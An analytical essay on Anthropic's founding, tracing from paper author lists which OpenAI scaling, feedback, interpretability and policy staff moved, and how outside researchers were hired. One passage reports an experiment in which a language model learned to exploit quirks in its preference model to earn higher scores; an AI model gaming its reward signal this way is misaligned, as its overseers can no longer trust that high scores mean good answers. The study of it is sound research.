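Safety was Dario Amodei's main job at OpenAI until about 2018. He ran research for the next two years, and his best-known project was GPT-3. Describing him as OpenAI's head of safety therefore wrongly suggests that safety was still his main job when he left.

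### The founders' reply

The founders answer that safety research needed the largest models. Amodei gave Hao this reason in 2019, when he was still at OpenAI and had no new company to defend: "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on". He said the model had to be good enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values and preferences.

Mann gave the example of debate, which OpenAI's researchers had tried as a way to make AI safer. The models were too weak to argue well, and the work produced "basically no results". He said in 2025 that the technique was now working. OpenAI's safety teams had reached a similar conclusion about language models in general. According to Hao, Geoffrey Irving, who had helped develop debate, took a memo in favour of scaling language models with him to DeepMind in 2019. Within months of GPT-3's publication, Reflection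 was applying its feedback methods to the version OpenAI sold.

This is good evidence that safety researchers wanted and used powerful models, but not that they needed one as large as GPT-3 as early as 2020. The feedback papers of 2019 and 2020 used much smaller language models and still got useful results. Olah's team had become known for its work on image-recognition networks, which were tiny by comparison. Olah later argued to 80,000 Hours that some safety problems appear only in large models. That is a reason to study the newest models, but it doesn't settle how quickly anyone should build the next one.

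Amodei's plan, as Hao describes it, also depended on OpenAI not releasing its models immediately. He wanted the company to scale as fast as possible and use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside customers in June 2020, a few weeks after it published the paper. The founders could reasonably say that this was one of the reasons they needed their own company, though critics could just as reasonably say that the release was predictable, since OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft the year before.

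### Where scaling research belongs

The table groups the founders by their main work at OpenAI in 2020. It also shows who had written safety papers and who had co-written the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3.

| Founder | Main work in 2020 | Safety papers signed | Scaling papers signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Scaling, as head of research | *Concrete Problems*; human feedback (2017, 2019, 2020) | Scaling laws, GPT-3 |
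| Daniela Amodei | Operations, as manager of safety and policy | None | None |
| Tom Brown | Scaling, as lead engineer | Human feedback (2017, 2019) | Scaling laws, GPT-3 |
| Jack Clark | Policy | None | GPT-3 |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling | None | Scaling laws, GPT-3 |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling | None | Scaling laws, GPT-3 |
| Chris Olah | Safety (interpretability) | *Concrete Problems*, *Zoom In* | None |

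The safety column covers only the five pre-split papers already mentioned and excludes policy papers. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Dario Amodei still oversaw some safety research as vice president, and Daniela Amodei could equally be listed under policy.

Olah was the only founder whose main work in 2020 was technical safety research. Three of the seven founders had done it at some point. If scaling research counts as safety research, the number rises to five, which is every technical founder. A generous count would also include Daniela Amodei for her title and Clark for his work on misuse, bringing the total to all seven. Counting Mann as an eighth founder would change little, since his work on GPT-3 would put him under scaling, along with four of the others.

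There are good reasons to count scaling work as safety research. A researcher who can forecast how good the next model will be has some warning of the dangers it may bring. The feedback methods also depended on models that could write well, which scaling produced. But a company can use the same forecasts to decide how large a model is worth paying for, as the GPT-3 team did. A scaling law also doesn't show whether a model will do what people want, or how to make it do so.

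Dario Amodei has drawn the same distinction. In remarks that Guo and colleagues quote, he said that the people who left OpenAI shared two beliefs. One was that models would keep getting better with more computing power, with almost no limit. The other was that developers needed "something in addition to just scaling the models up", namely alignment or safety, because adding computing power does not set a model's values.

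By his own description, scaling is not safety research, though he thought safety research needed it. So it is more accurate to describe the founders as scaling researchers, some with a background in safety, who joined with OpenAI's head of interpretability and the people who ran its policy and safety departments. His view also explains why they could sincerely regard Anthropic as a safety company even though most of its technical founders were experts in building large models.

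## Which OpenAI groups sent people, and which mostly stayed?

The scaling group was the only OpenAI research group whose core members moved to Anthropic together. Nobody from Reflection, the human feedback team, appears on Anthropic's first papers. The head of interpretability moved without his co-authors, and some of the policy staff moved while others stayed. So a scaling researcher led Anthropic's first work on human feedback, and people who had not co-authored any of OpenAI's feedback papers ran most of the experiments.

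The evidence comes mainly from author lists. Papers often come out months after the research, and authors who have changed jobs usually note their new employer. The most useful list is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021), the paper on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer programs. The list is a partial record of OpenAI's staff about six months after the split. Of the 58 authors, 53 gave OpenAI as their employer, four were at Anthropic (Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph), and one had moved to the drone company Zipline.

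### Scaling

The first scaling laws paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), had ten authors, and five went to Anthropic. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Tom Henighan ran the experiments on an older type of network, and Amodei gave guidance. The fifth was Tom Brown. Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu stayed at OpenAI. The other two authors, Benjamin Chess and Rewon Child, don't appear on any of Anthropic's early papers.

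In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, reported similar laws for images, video and mathematical problems. This was a bigger project, and more of its authors stayed. Six, including Mark Chen and Nick Ryder, were still at OpenAI when the Codex paper came out. But the three corresponding authors, Henighan, Kaplan and McCandlish, all left.

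All four authors of the next paper moved. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much a model gains from reading ordinary text before it trains on a small amount of Python code. They measured the gain as $D_T$, the extra Python that a model without the earlier reading would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, they found

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta},$$

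where $D_F$ is the amount of Python the model did train on, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For text followed by Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times larger was worth about as much as collecting a hundred times more code.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer", published on 2 February 2021, includes notes that Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish did the work at OpenAI, which suggests they had already left. Danny Hernandez, the first author, has no such note, so he was probably still at OpenAI, although he gave a personal email address. He was at Anthropic by December, so he probably left during 2021, a little after the main group.

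Nicholas Joseph signed none of the three scaling papers. The Codex paper shows that he worked at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by July 2021. He and Henighan both helped build and maintain Anthropic's system for training large models across many chips.

The people who had made GPT-3 run were less likely to move to Anthropic than those who had forecast its performance. According to the contribution notes in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), seven people wrote the model and its training software. Brown, Ben Mann and Amodei moved, and the other four did not. A separate group of six tuned OpenAI's computer clusters to run the largest models efficiently, and none of them appears on Anthropic's early papers. This helps explain why Chris Olah found researchers running Anthropic's cluster in the summer of 2021. One of them, Henighan, managed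 it alongside his research.

### Did Anthropic take OpenAI's RLHF researchers?

The table covers the 11 people who wrote one or both of OpenAI's two papers on training language models from human feedback (Ziegler et al., 2019; Stiennon et al., 2020).

| Researcher | Feedback papers | Later affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2019, 2020 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | 2019 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 2019, 2020 | Alignment Research Center |
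| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | DeepMind, from 2019 |
| Ryan Lowe | 2020 | OpenAI, March 2022 |
| Long Ouyang | 2020 | OpenAI, March 2022 |
| Jeff Wu | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI, March 2022 |
| Alec Radford | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI, July 2021 |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI, on a September 2021 paper |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI, on a September 2021 paper |
| Chelsea Voss | 2020 | Unclear, but on none of Anthropic's early papers |

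Only two of the 11 went to Anthropic, and neither had been in Reflection. The paper by Stiennon and colleagues credits seven of its nine authors with carrying out the project for Reflection, and none of the seven went to Anthropic. Christiano also gave seven as the size of the team that autumn.

Christiano did leave OpenAI, but for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded to do theoretical alignment work. The evidence on Ziegler and Stiennon is less certain. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) lists all its authors under OpenAI without marking any departures, so the two may have left by the time it came out. Neither is listed as an author on OpenAI's next big feedback paper.

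That paper was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. It lists Amanda Askell among its 20 authors, with a note that she did the work at OpenAI and had since joined Anthropic. She is the best example in support of the common claim, since she had worked on feedback for GPT-3. But she was not one of the nine primary authors, and at OpenAI she had mainly worked on policy.

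OpenAI also kept producing feedback research, which would have been difficult if Anthropic had taken the team. In the book project, a model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had covered a whole novel. People could check each step without reading the book. Reflection had spent most of its time on this line of work in late 2020. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Lowe led the new alignment team with Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 feedback paper at DeepMind.

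The claim is therefore wrong about the people who did OpenAI's feedback research day to day, though two of Anthropic's leaders had helped start that research.

### Who did the feedback work instead

Anthropic published two papers on the subject in its first 16 months. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) studied preference models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added reinforcement learning. Both papers describe what each author did.

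Kaplan conceived and led both projects. Askell is listed first on the earlier paper only because its core contributors are in alphabetical order. Yuntao Bai ran most of the reinforcement learning experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the software for them. Kaplan, Bai, Jones and Ndousse had not signed OpenAI's feedback papers of 2019 and 2020. Ndousse is not on any of OpenAI's scaling or Codex papers either, so there is no good reason to count him as a transfer from any of these groups, even if he spent some time at the company.

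The OpenAI veterans mostly directed the work and built infrastructure. Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning system. Brown led the engineering, and Mann led development of the website where people talked to the models and chose between answers. Askell recruited and trained the first workers, ran the first tests in which people compared models, and helped design the website.

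Bai and colleagues wrote that they did "not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models". Their training had been unstable, and they had tried only rudimentary adjustments to the settings. A company that had hired the Reflection team would have had little reason to write this. Amodei and Brown had some experience, but the model in their 2019 paper had 774 million parameters, and Anthropic was now training one with 52 billion.

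The first paper also had trouble with its human judges. They clearly preferred larger models to smaller ones up to 13 billion parameters, but rated the 52-billion model about the same as the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two were equally good, and blamed the result on the workers' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Reflection had dealt with a similar problem in 2020 by managing its workers more closely. Anthropic could read about that solution but had not hired the people who made it work.

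Askell and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions and Leike and Wu for comments on a draft. All three commented on the second paper, as did Jacob Hilton, an InstructGPT author. The groups were evidently on good enough terms to read each other's work.

### What the two papers inherited

Most of the method came from OpenAI's published papers. In their 2019 paper Ziegler and colleagues had trained a language model to maximise

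$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the preference model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\rho$ is the model before this training began. The second term is a penalty that grows when the new model becomes much more likely than the old one to give a particular answer, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well. Stiennon and colleagues kept this design, and so did Bai and colleagues. All three groups also used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which John Schulman and others had developed at OpenAI. Anthropic also used OpenAI's data, drawing on the roughly 65,000 human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released.

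The experimental approach came from scaling research. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. They then compared training models to imitate examples of good behaviour with training them to score good examples above bad ones. Scoring worked much better when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with summaries, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It made little difference when an answer was either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails a test.

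They also looked for ways to use less human feedback, which is expensive. Before training a preference model on that feedback, they trained it on public data that already contained people's judgments, such as votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Large models then learned more from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. Hernandez, Kaplan and their co-authors had studied almost the same question with Python a few months earlier.

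Even the simplest method they tried worked better on larger models. They put 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant was always polite and helpful, before the user's request. These examples made large models less likely to produce toxic text. On programming tests, the examples hurt small models but slightly helped the two largest.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. Small models became worse at standard language tests after the training, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions with them. Anyone who had studied only small models would have concluded that making a model safer makes it less capable. This is better evidence for the founders' view that safety research needs large models than anything they had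 in 2020. But the 13-billion-parameter model was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, so the result doesn't show that they had needed a model as large as GPT-3.

In the second paper, Bai and colleagues also tested whether a model might learn to write bad answers that score well, a problem Olah had raised in 2021. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained the language model to score well on the first preference model and checked its answers with the second. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first preference model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks in the first. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's InstructGPT team went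 no higher than 6 billion.

They fitted a scaling law to the preference models as well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. By this formula, doubling the data raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model's size. It held only for the data on helpfulness, and the results on OpenAI's summaries looked quite different. Still, it is the kind of calculation that Kaplan and McCandlish had done for GPT-3, now applied to the practical choice between paying for more feedback and training a bigger model.

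Anthropic also carried over work on code from OpenAI. Kaplan was one of six people credited with equal contributions to the Codex paper. Anthropic trained similar models on Python and tested them on the 164 programming problems the Codex team wrote.

### Interpretability

*Zoom In* had six authors, and only Olah appears on Anthropic's first papers. Michael Petrov was still at OpenAI in July 2021. The other four are on neither the Codex paper nor Anthropic's early papers, so the author lists don't show where they were.

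The research programme still moved with Olah. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues presented *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a counterpart for language models to the Circuits articles on image networks. The goal was the same, but GPT-3 and similar language models are transformers, a different type of network. Transformers break text into tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention heads to carry information from one token to another. The image networks Olah's team had studied had no attention heads, so much of the earlier method did not apply.

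The team started with the smallest transformers it could, keeping only the attention layers and using at most two of them. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so researchers can rewrite the whole model as a sum of separate paths from input to output and study the paths one at a time. A model with no attention layers can only learn which token tends to follow the current one. With one attention layer, it can also use a single earlier token to adjust its guess.

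With two layers, attention heads can work in sequence, and the team found a new kind that it named induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. If a name appeared once in a text, the head can complete it the second time. The team argued that these heads explain how small models learn from the text they are given without further training. But the team had made much less progress on the layers it had removed, which it called a major weakness.

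This work required fluency in linear algebra and patience with tiny models, but little experience with image networks. Elhage and colleagues name three core researchers: Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson. None of them had co-written *Zoom In*. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda particularly credited Olah, Elhage and Olsson. Henighan, Joseph and Mann, all formerly of OpenAI, were among the core infrastructure contributors. Olah had therefore continued an existing research programme with a new team, with technical support from people who had worked on large language models.

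Olsson had left OpenAI by 2018, so she does not count as a transfer. Matuschak, however, lists her with Olah among the departing employees who founded Anthropic.

### Policy

Of the people who worked on policy at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Askell moved to Anthropic, while Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry stayed. Brundage, Krueger and Sastry all gave OpenAI as their employer on the Codex paper. Daniela Amodei, who had managed both safety and policy, also went to Anthropic.

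Clark stayed in the same field and led Anthropic's work on AI's effects on society. Askell's job changed more. She came up with the description of a well-behaved model as helpful, honest and harmless, which became the first paper's definition of alignment, and then helped design the tests for it. She had argued in 2019 for hiring people who understood human judgment, and at Anthropic she helped collect human judgments.

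### Transfer rates

The table counts people by the papers they co-wrote, except in the policy row, which counts the five staff named above. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Group at OpenAI | Moved to Anthropic | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling (papers of January 2020 and February 2021) | Dario Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Hernandez, Kaplan, McCandlish | 6 of 11 |
| Human feedback (papers of 2019 and 2020) | Dario Amodei, Brown | 2 of 11 |
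| Reflection alone | None | 0 of 7 |
| Interpretability (*Zoom In*) | Olah | 1 of 6 |
| Policy | Askell, Clark | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3 training software | Dario Amodei, Brown, Mann | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-3 computer clusters | None | 0 of 6 |

The groups are small, and their rates depend on who counts as a member. Irving had left OpenAI before the split, for example, and OpenAI had more policy staff than the five in the table. Adding the October 2020 paper would lower the rate for scaling, because many of its authors stayed. Counting only people who made scaling their main research would raise it, because Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Hernandez all moved. Choices like these would not close the gap between scaling and Reflection. Voss is the only member of Reflection whose later employer is unclear, and even if she had gone to Anthropic, the team's rate would be one in seven.

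## Who was hired from outside OpenAI, and how were they found?

Anthropic's main papers up to April 2022 name 32 people. Thirteen of them had worked at OpenAI, and the other 19 apparently had not. Just over half the people named on the first paper were former OpenAI staff, compared with less than two-fifths on the fourth. Most outside hiring seems to have begun in the second half of 2021. Some of the new hires already knew the founders, and the company also advertised through a careers podcast and at least one professional mailing list. The number of people who came by each route is not public.

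### How the count works

The count uses four papers. Askell and colleagues published their study of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in December 2021, and the interpretability team published its paper on transformer circuits later that month. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (February 2022), discusses what the growth of language models means for policy. Bai and colleagues published their paper on human feedback in April 2022. Each person counts once, under the first paper that names them.

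Past employment at OpenAI is fairly easy to show. Ten of the 13 former employees had co-written OpenAI's papers on GPT-3, on code or on scaling laws for transfer. Interviews and press reports describe the OpenAI jobs of the other three, Chris Olah, Daniela Amodei and Catherine Olsson. Olsson is included although she left well before the split.

It is harder to show that someone never worked at OpenAI than to show that they did. A person who spent a year there without being credited on a paper would look like an outsider. Kamal Ndousse is the most doubtful case. He is counted as an outsider, and reclassifying him would change each total by one.

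### Who did what on the first paper

The first paper has 22 authors. Symbols mark six of them as core research contributors: Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Ben Mann. Three more are marked as core infrastructure contributors: Tom Henighan, Andy Jones and Nicholas Joseph. Six of the seven founders are at the end of the list, with Jared Kaplan last as the contact author. The other seven authors have no label.

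Only two of the six core researchers, Askell and Mann, had worked at OpenAI. Of the other four, Bai and Chen together ran many of the experiments on preference models and wrote the code for training and testing them. Drain trained the models that write programs, and Ganguli measured how often the models produced toxic text. Two of the three infrastructure contributors, Henighan and Joseph, had also worked at OpenAI. The third, Jones, built much of the system that generates text from the trained models.

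The transformer circuits paper and the February 2022 paper use similar labels. Together, the three papers list 11 different people as core researchers, seven of them from outside OpenAI, and six as core infrastructure contributors, three of them from outside. The founders and their former colleagues therefore led most of the projects, but newcomers did much of the daily research within the company's first year. The labels are the company's own, and they leave out people who worked steadily on something no single paper covered.

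The order of the names also gives a small clue about Mann, whose status as a founder is disputed. The first paper lists him among the core contributors, while the April 2022 paper lists him between Olah and Kaplan in the final group, with the same six founders.

### The 32 authors

The table lists everyone by first paper. "Assistant" is the paper by Askell and colleagues, "Circuits" is the one on transformer circuits, "Predictability" is the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and "Feedback" is the one by Bai and colleagues. A dash means the papers and the cited biographies do not give the detail. The last column classifies people by the main work the papers credit to them. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

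| Person | Earlier employer or university | Discipline | At OpenAI before? | First paper | Main work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Physics | Yes | Assistant | Management |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | Philosophy | Yes | Assistant | Experiments |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Software engineering | Yes | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | Journalism | Yes | Assistant | Policy and data collection |
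| Tom Henighan | OpenAI | Physics | Yes | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Danny Hernandez | OpenAI | — | Yes | Assistant | Pretraining |
| Nicholas Joseph | OpenAI | — | Yes | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Jared Kaplan | Johns Hopkins, OpenAI | Physics | Yes | Assistant | Experiments |
| Ben Mann | OpenAI | Software engineering | Yes | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Sam McCandlish | OpenAI | Physics | Yes | Assistant | Pretraining |
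| Chris Olah | OpenAI | Machine learning | Yes | Assistant | Interpretability |
| Catherine Olsson | OpenAI, then Google Brain | Software engineering | Yes | Assistant | Interpretability |
| Yuntao Bai | Caltech | Physics | No | Assistant | Experiments |
| Anna Chen | — | — | No | Assistant | Experiments |
| Nova DasSarma | — | — | No | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Dawn Drain | — | — | No | Assistant | Experiments |
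| Nelson Elhage | — | — | No | Assistant | Interpretability |
| Deep Ganguli | — | — | No | Assistant | Policy and data collection |
| Zac Hatfield-Dodds | — | — | No | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Andy Jones | — | Software engineering | No | Assistant | Infrastructure |
| Jackson Kernion | — | — | No | Assistant | Policy and data collection |
| Kamal Ndousse | — | — | Unclear | Assistant | Infrastructure |
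| Tom Conerly | — | — | No | Circuits | Infrastructure |
| Liane Lovitt | — | — | No | Circuits | Policy and data collection |
| Neel Nanda | — | — | No | Circuits | Interpretability |
| Daniela Amodei | OpenAI | English literature | Yes | Predictability | Management |
| Sheer El-Showk | — | — | No | Predictability | Pretraining |
| Stanislav Fort | — | — | No | Predictability | Experiments |
| Scott Johnston | — | — | No | Predictability | Pretraining |
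| Shauna Kravec | — | — | No | Predictability | Experiments |
| Tristan Hume | — | — | No | Feedback | Infrastructure |
| Saurav Kadavath | — | — | No | Feedback | Experiments |

Bai's entry in LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, describes him as a former postdoctoral scholar in theoretical high-energy physics at Caltech. Jones called himself an engineer when he wrote about his job.

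The table gives a discipline for 13 of the 32 people: five physicists, four software engineers, one other scientist (Olah), and three people from other fields. These are minimum figures, because the other 19 people have no stated discipline. The table gives a discipline for 11 of the 13 people who had worked at OpenAI but for only two of the 19 who had not, so it does not show that Anthropic hired few scientists from elsewhere.

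The work people did at Anthropic is much better documented, because all four papers describe individual contributions.

| Main work | Former OpenAI staff | People from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 6 |
| Experiments | 2 | 6 |
| Pretraining | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 2 |
| Policy and data collection | 1 | 3 |
| Management | 2 | 0 |

Twelve of the 19 outside hires worked mainly on infrastructure or experiments. For example, DasSarma managed the computer cluster, and Conerly and Hatfield-Dodds sped up text generation by large models. Kadavath tested how the mix of helpful and harmless examples affected training. Fort worked on detecting requests unlike those a model normally receives, which could help the model reject harmful ones.

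Three of the hires from outside OpenAI did work that mainly involved people. Kernion managed the workers who compared the models' answers, and ran most of the comparisons between models. Ganguli led the collection of red-teaming data, for which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Lovitt helped design the interface those workers used, and suggested how to explain the February 2022 paper to policymakers.

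Some people could go in another row. Elhage did a good deal of engineering as well as interpretability research, Askell helped run the data collection, and Mann led it for a time. But moving a few people would not change the main result, that Anthropic hired outsiders for nearly every kind of work. The exception is management, where both people listed are founders.

### The falling share of OpenAI veterans

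| Paper | Authors | Former OpenAI staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Transformer circuits, December 2021 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | 30 | 13 | 43% |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | 31 | 12 | 39% |

The same 12 OpenAI veterans co-wrote all four papers, and a thirteenth, Daniela Amodei, co-wrote only the one by Ganguli and colleagues. Their share falls because the number of outsiders grew from ten on the first paper to 19 on the last. If Olsson is not counted as a veteran, the shares drop to 50, 44, 40 and 35 per cent. Counting Ndousse as a former OpenAI employee raises the original figures by three to five percentage points. Either way, the share falls by about the same amount from the first paper to the last.

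Some people were working with the team before they first appeared as authors. Askell and colleagues thank Lovitt for supporting their project and commenting on the draft. Nanda also seems to have arrived before his first paper, since the circuits paper describes a long series of conversations between him, Elhage, Olsson and Olah. Some of the fall between the two December papers therefore reflects who helped with which project.

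The OpenAI veterans' share of the staff fell more steeply according to the company's own figures. If all 13 veterans were among the 17 people Olah counted in the summer of 2021, they made up about three-quarters of the staff. By April 2022, when the company had around 40 people, the same 13 made up about a third. The first share is less certain because Hernandez and Olsson may not have arrived by the summer.

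If 11 to 13 of the company's 17 people in the summer had worked at OpenAI, at most six were outsiders, including any operations staff. The company's first paper, in December, listed ten outsiders as authors. So at least four of the ten, and probably more, joined in the second half of the year, after the first funding round.

### How complete is the list?

The 32 authors would be 80 per cent of the roughly 40 people Anthropic reported in April 2022. The true overlap may be a little smaller. Nanda later wrote that he no longer worked there, and anyone who left before April would not be among the 40. Some authors may also have been visitors or contractors. All four papers list Anthropic as everyone's only affiliation, which doesn't distinguish visitors or contractors from permanent staff.

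Some of the 32 probably joined after the first year. Twenty-five were listed as authors on a paper by the end of December 2021, and Daniela Amodei was there from the start, so 26 of them were involved with the company in 2021. The other six are El-Showk, Fort, Johnston, Kravec, Hume and Kadavath. The first four are listed on the version of the February paper prepared for a June 2022 conference, but they could have been added as authors after February. All six had joined by April 2022, when Bai and colleagues credited each of them with work on the feedback project.

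Published start dates would settle this, but they are scarce. The Org's page on Tom Henighan gives his start date as January 2021, and on his personal website he calls himself one of the company's first employees. The two accounts agree, but Henighan was already known to have moved with the founders.

The largest gap in the record is operations staff, though the papers' acknowledgements give some idea of who is missing. Askell and colleagues thank Jia Yuan Loke, Taylor Rogalski and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, together with Daniela Amodei and Lovitt, for "support with this project". Bai and colleagues also thank Loke and Telleen-Lawton, along with Jamie Kerr and Rebecca Raible. Both papers thank outside academics separately for comments on the draft, so the five people who were thanked for support but were never authors probably worked for Anthropic.

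Adding these five to the 32 authors gives 37, close to the reported 40. The match may be partly luck, since some of the people acknowledged may not have been employees, and a few people may have joined and left. But it suggests that the papers name most of the early staff and that no large group of researchers is missing. If Anthropic did employ 40 people and 32 of them were authors, only about eight employees were never authors.

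### Former colleagues and acquaintances

The founders had worked with many of the people they needed. Olsson, for example, was not at OpenAI when Anthropic started, but she had been Olah's colleague at Google Brain until he left in late 2018.

In February 2021, Ganguli and Clark published a paper on the abilities and social effects of large language models with Alex Tamkin and Miles Brundage, who stayed at OpenAI. By December, Ganguli was a core researcher at Anthropic, and he, Clark and Dario Amodei then wrote most of the paper on predictability. Clark had therefore seen Ganguli's work before Anthropic hired him, but the papers do not show who suggested the job.

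Bai and Kaplan both came from theoretical physics, a field small enough for people to know one another's work. A personal introduction is therefore plausible, but their shared background doesn't show that one took place. Referrals rarely leave any public record beyond a new name on a paper, so they could account for many of the 19 outside hires or very few.

Anthropic also had something to offer people who had no connection to its founders. Ganguli and colleagues found a widening gap between universities and companies in the computing power used for their largest experiments. Researchers who wanted to study the largest models had good reason to leave a university, but few companies would let them study them with safety as the main purpose. The paper also listed access to engineering talent as a barrier to building such models, and Anthropic recruited to address the same problem.

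### Advertisements and careers advice

Anthropic began recruiting publicly with its May 2021 funding announcement. That summer Olah described several open jobs on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had for years encouraged listeners to consider AI safety. In a 2018 interview on the podcast, Olsson and Daniel Ziegler had explained how programmers could move into the field. Programmers who followed that advice then would have been promising applicants by 2021.

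Anthropic tried to reach a wider audience in November, when Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, wrote to the mailing list of Women in Machine Learning, a professional network. He pointed readers to a job advertisement and a longer essay about the work, and gave his email address for anyone with questions or doubts about applying. The company wanted people who could contribute code to the major machine-learning libraries, the shared software that most researchers in the field rely on.

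The message shows that the company was not recruiting only among people who already worked on AI safety. The organisation was small, and an engineer rather than a recruiter was answering applicants' questions. Jones sent the message on 29 November, days before the first paper appeared, so it cannot have brought in any of that paper's authors and is unlikely to have brought in anyone who started work in 2021. It could have reached some of the people whose names first appear on the 2022 papers.

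The podcast came out early enough to have had some effect on hiring. At least four outsiders probably joined between the summer and December, and any of them could have heard it. They could just as easily have heard about the company from a friend, and many people in a field this small would have heard about it both ways.

By late 2022 the company had recruiters, but the founders still took part in recruiting. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes visiting the office for lunch after his interviews had gone well, while he was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. One of the co-founders took him aside for a long conversation about how to make AI go well. The co-founder said that serious people in Washington were following the subject closely and trusted him. Vendrov thinks in retrospect that this was when he decided to join. He wrote from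 memory four years later and changed some personal details. His account begins in October 2022, so it is only indirect evidence about the first year, but the founders had even more reason to recruit in person when the company was smaller.

### The connection to effective altruism

Effective altruism helped shape the group before Anthropic existed. Many of the people concerned with safety at OpenAI were early followers of the movement. Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first hundred people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. Amodei had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and a major funder of AI safety research.

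Several investors were close to it too, including Tallinn, who led the first funding round, and Bankman-Fried, who led the second. According to Anthropic, the second round also included Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who both worked for Bankman-Fried's companies. The second round came too late to explain the early hiring, since nearly all of the 32 authors had already joined when Anthropic announced it.

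Evidence about the other employees is much weaker. Nolan (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. She attributes both to the founders' concern about safety at OpenAI. She gives no figures and does not say how many employees count as early.

The list of authors allows a rough test of Nolan's first claim, since a majority of the 32 would be 17 people. Published sources connect seven of the former OpenAI staff with safety before 2021. Dario Amodei, Brown and Olah had co-written technical papers on it, Askell had argued for hiring social scientists to work on it, Olsson had advised others on how to enter the field, Daniela Amodei had managed it, and Henighan had apparently belonged to OpenAI's safety team. For Nolan to be right about these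 32, at least ten more would have to come from the safety community. Only six other authors had worked at OpenAI, so at least four of the ten would have to be outsiders.

The total depends heavily on the definition, as Henighan's case shows. The Org lists him as a member of OpenAI's safety team from July 2019 to January 2021, while he describes his work at OpenAI as research on scaling laws. These can both be true if OpenAI placed some of its scaling research within the safety team. If Kaplan, McCandlish and Hernandez worked under the same arrangement, the total rises from seven to ten, and only seven others would be needed for Nolan's claim to be true. However, The Org is an outside directory, and one entry is not enough to show how OpenAI organised a whole group.

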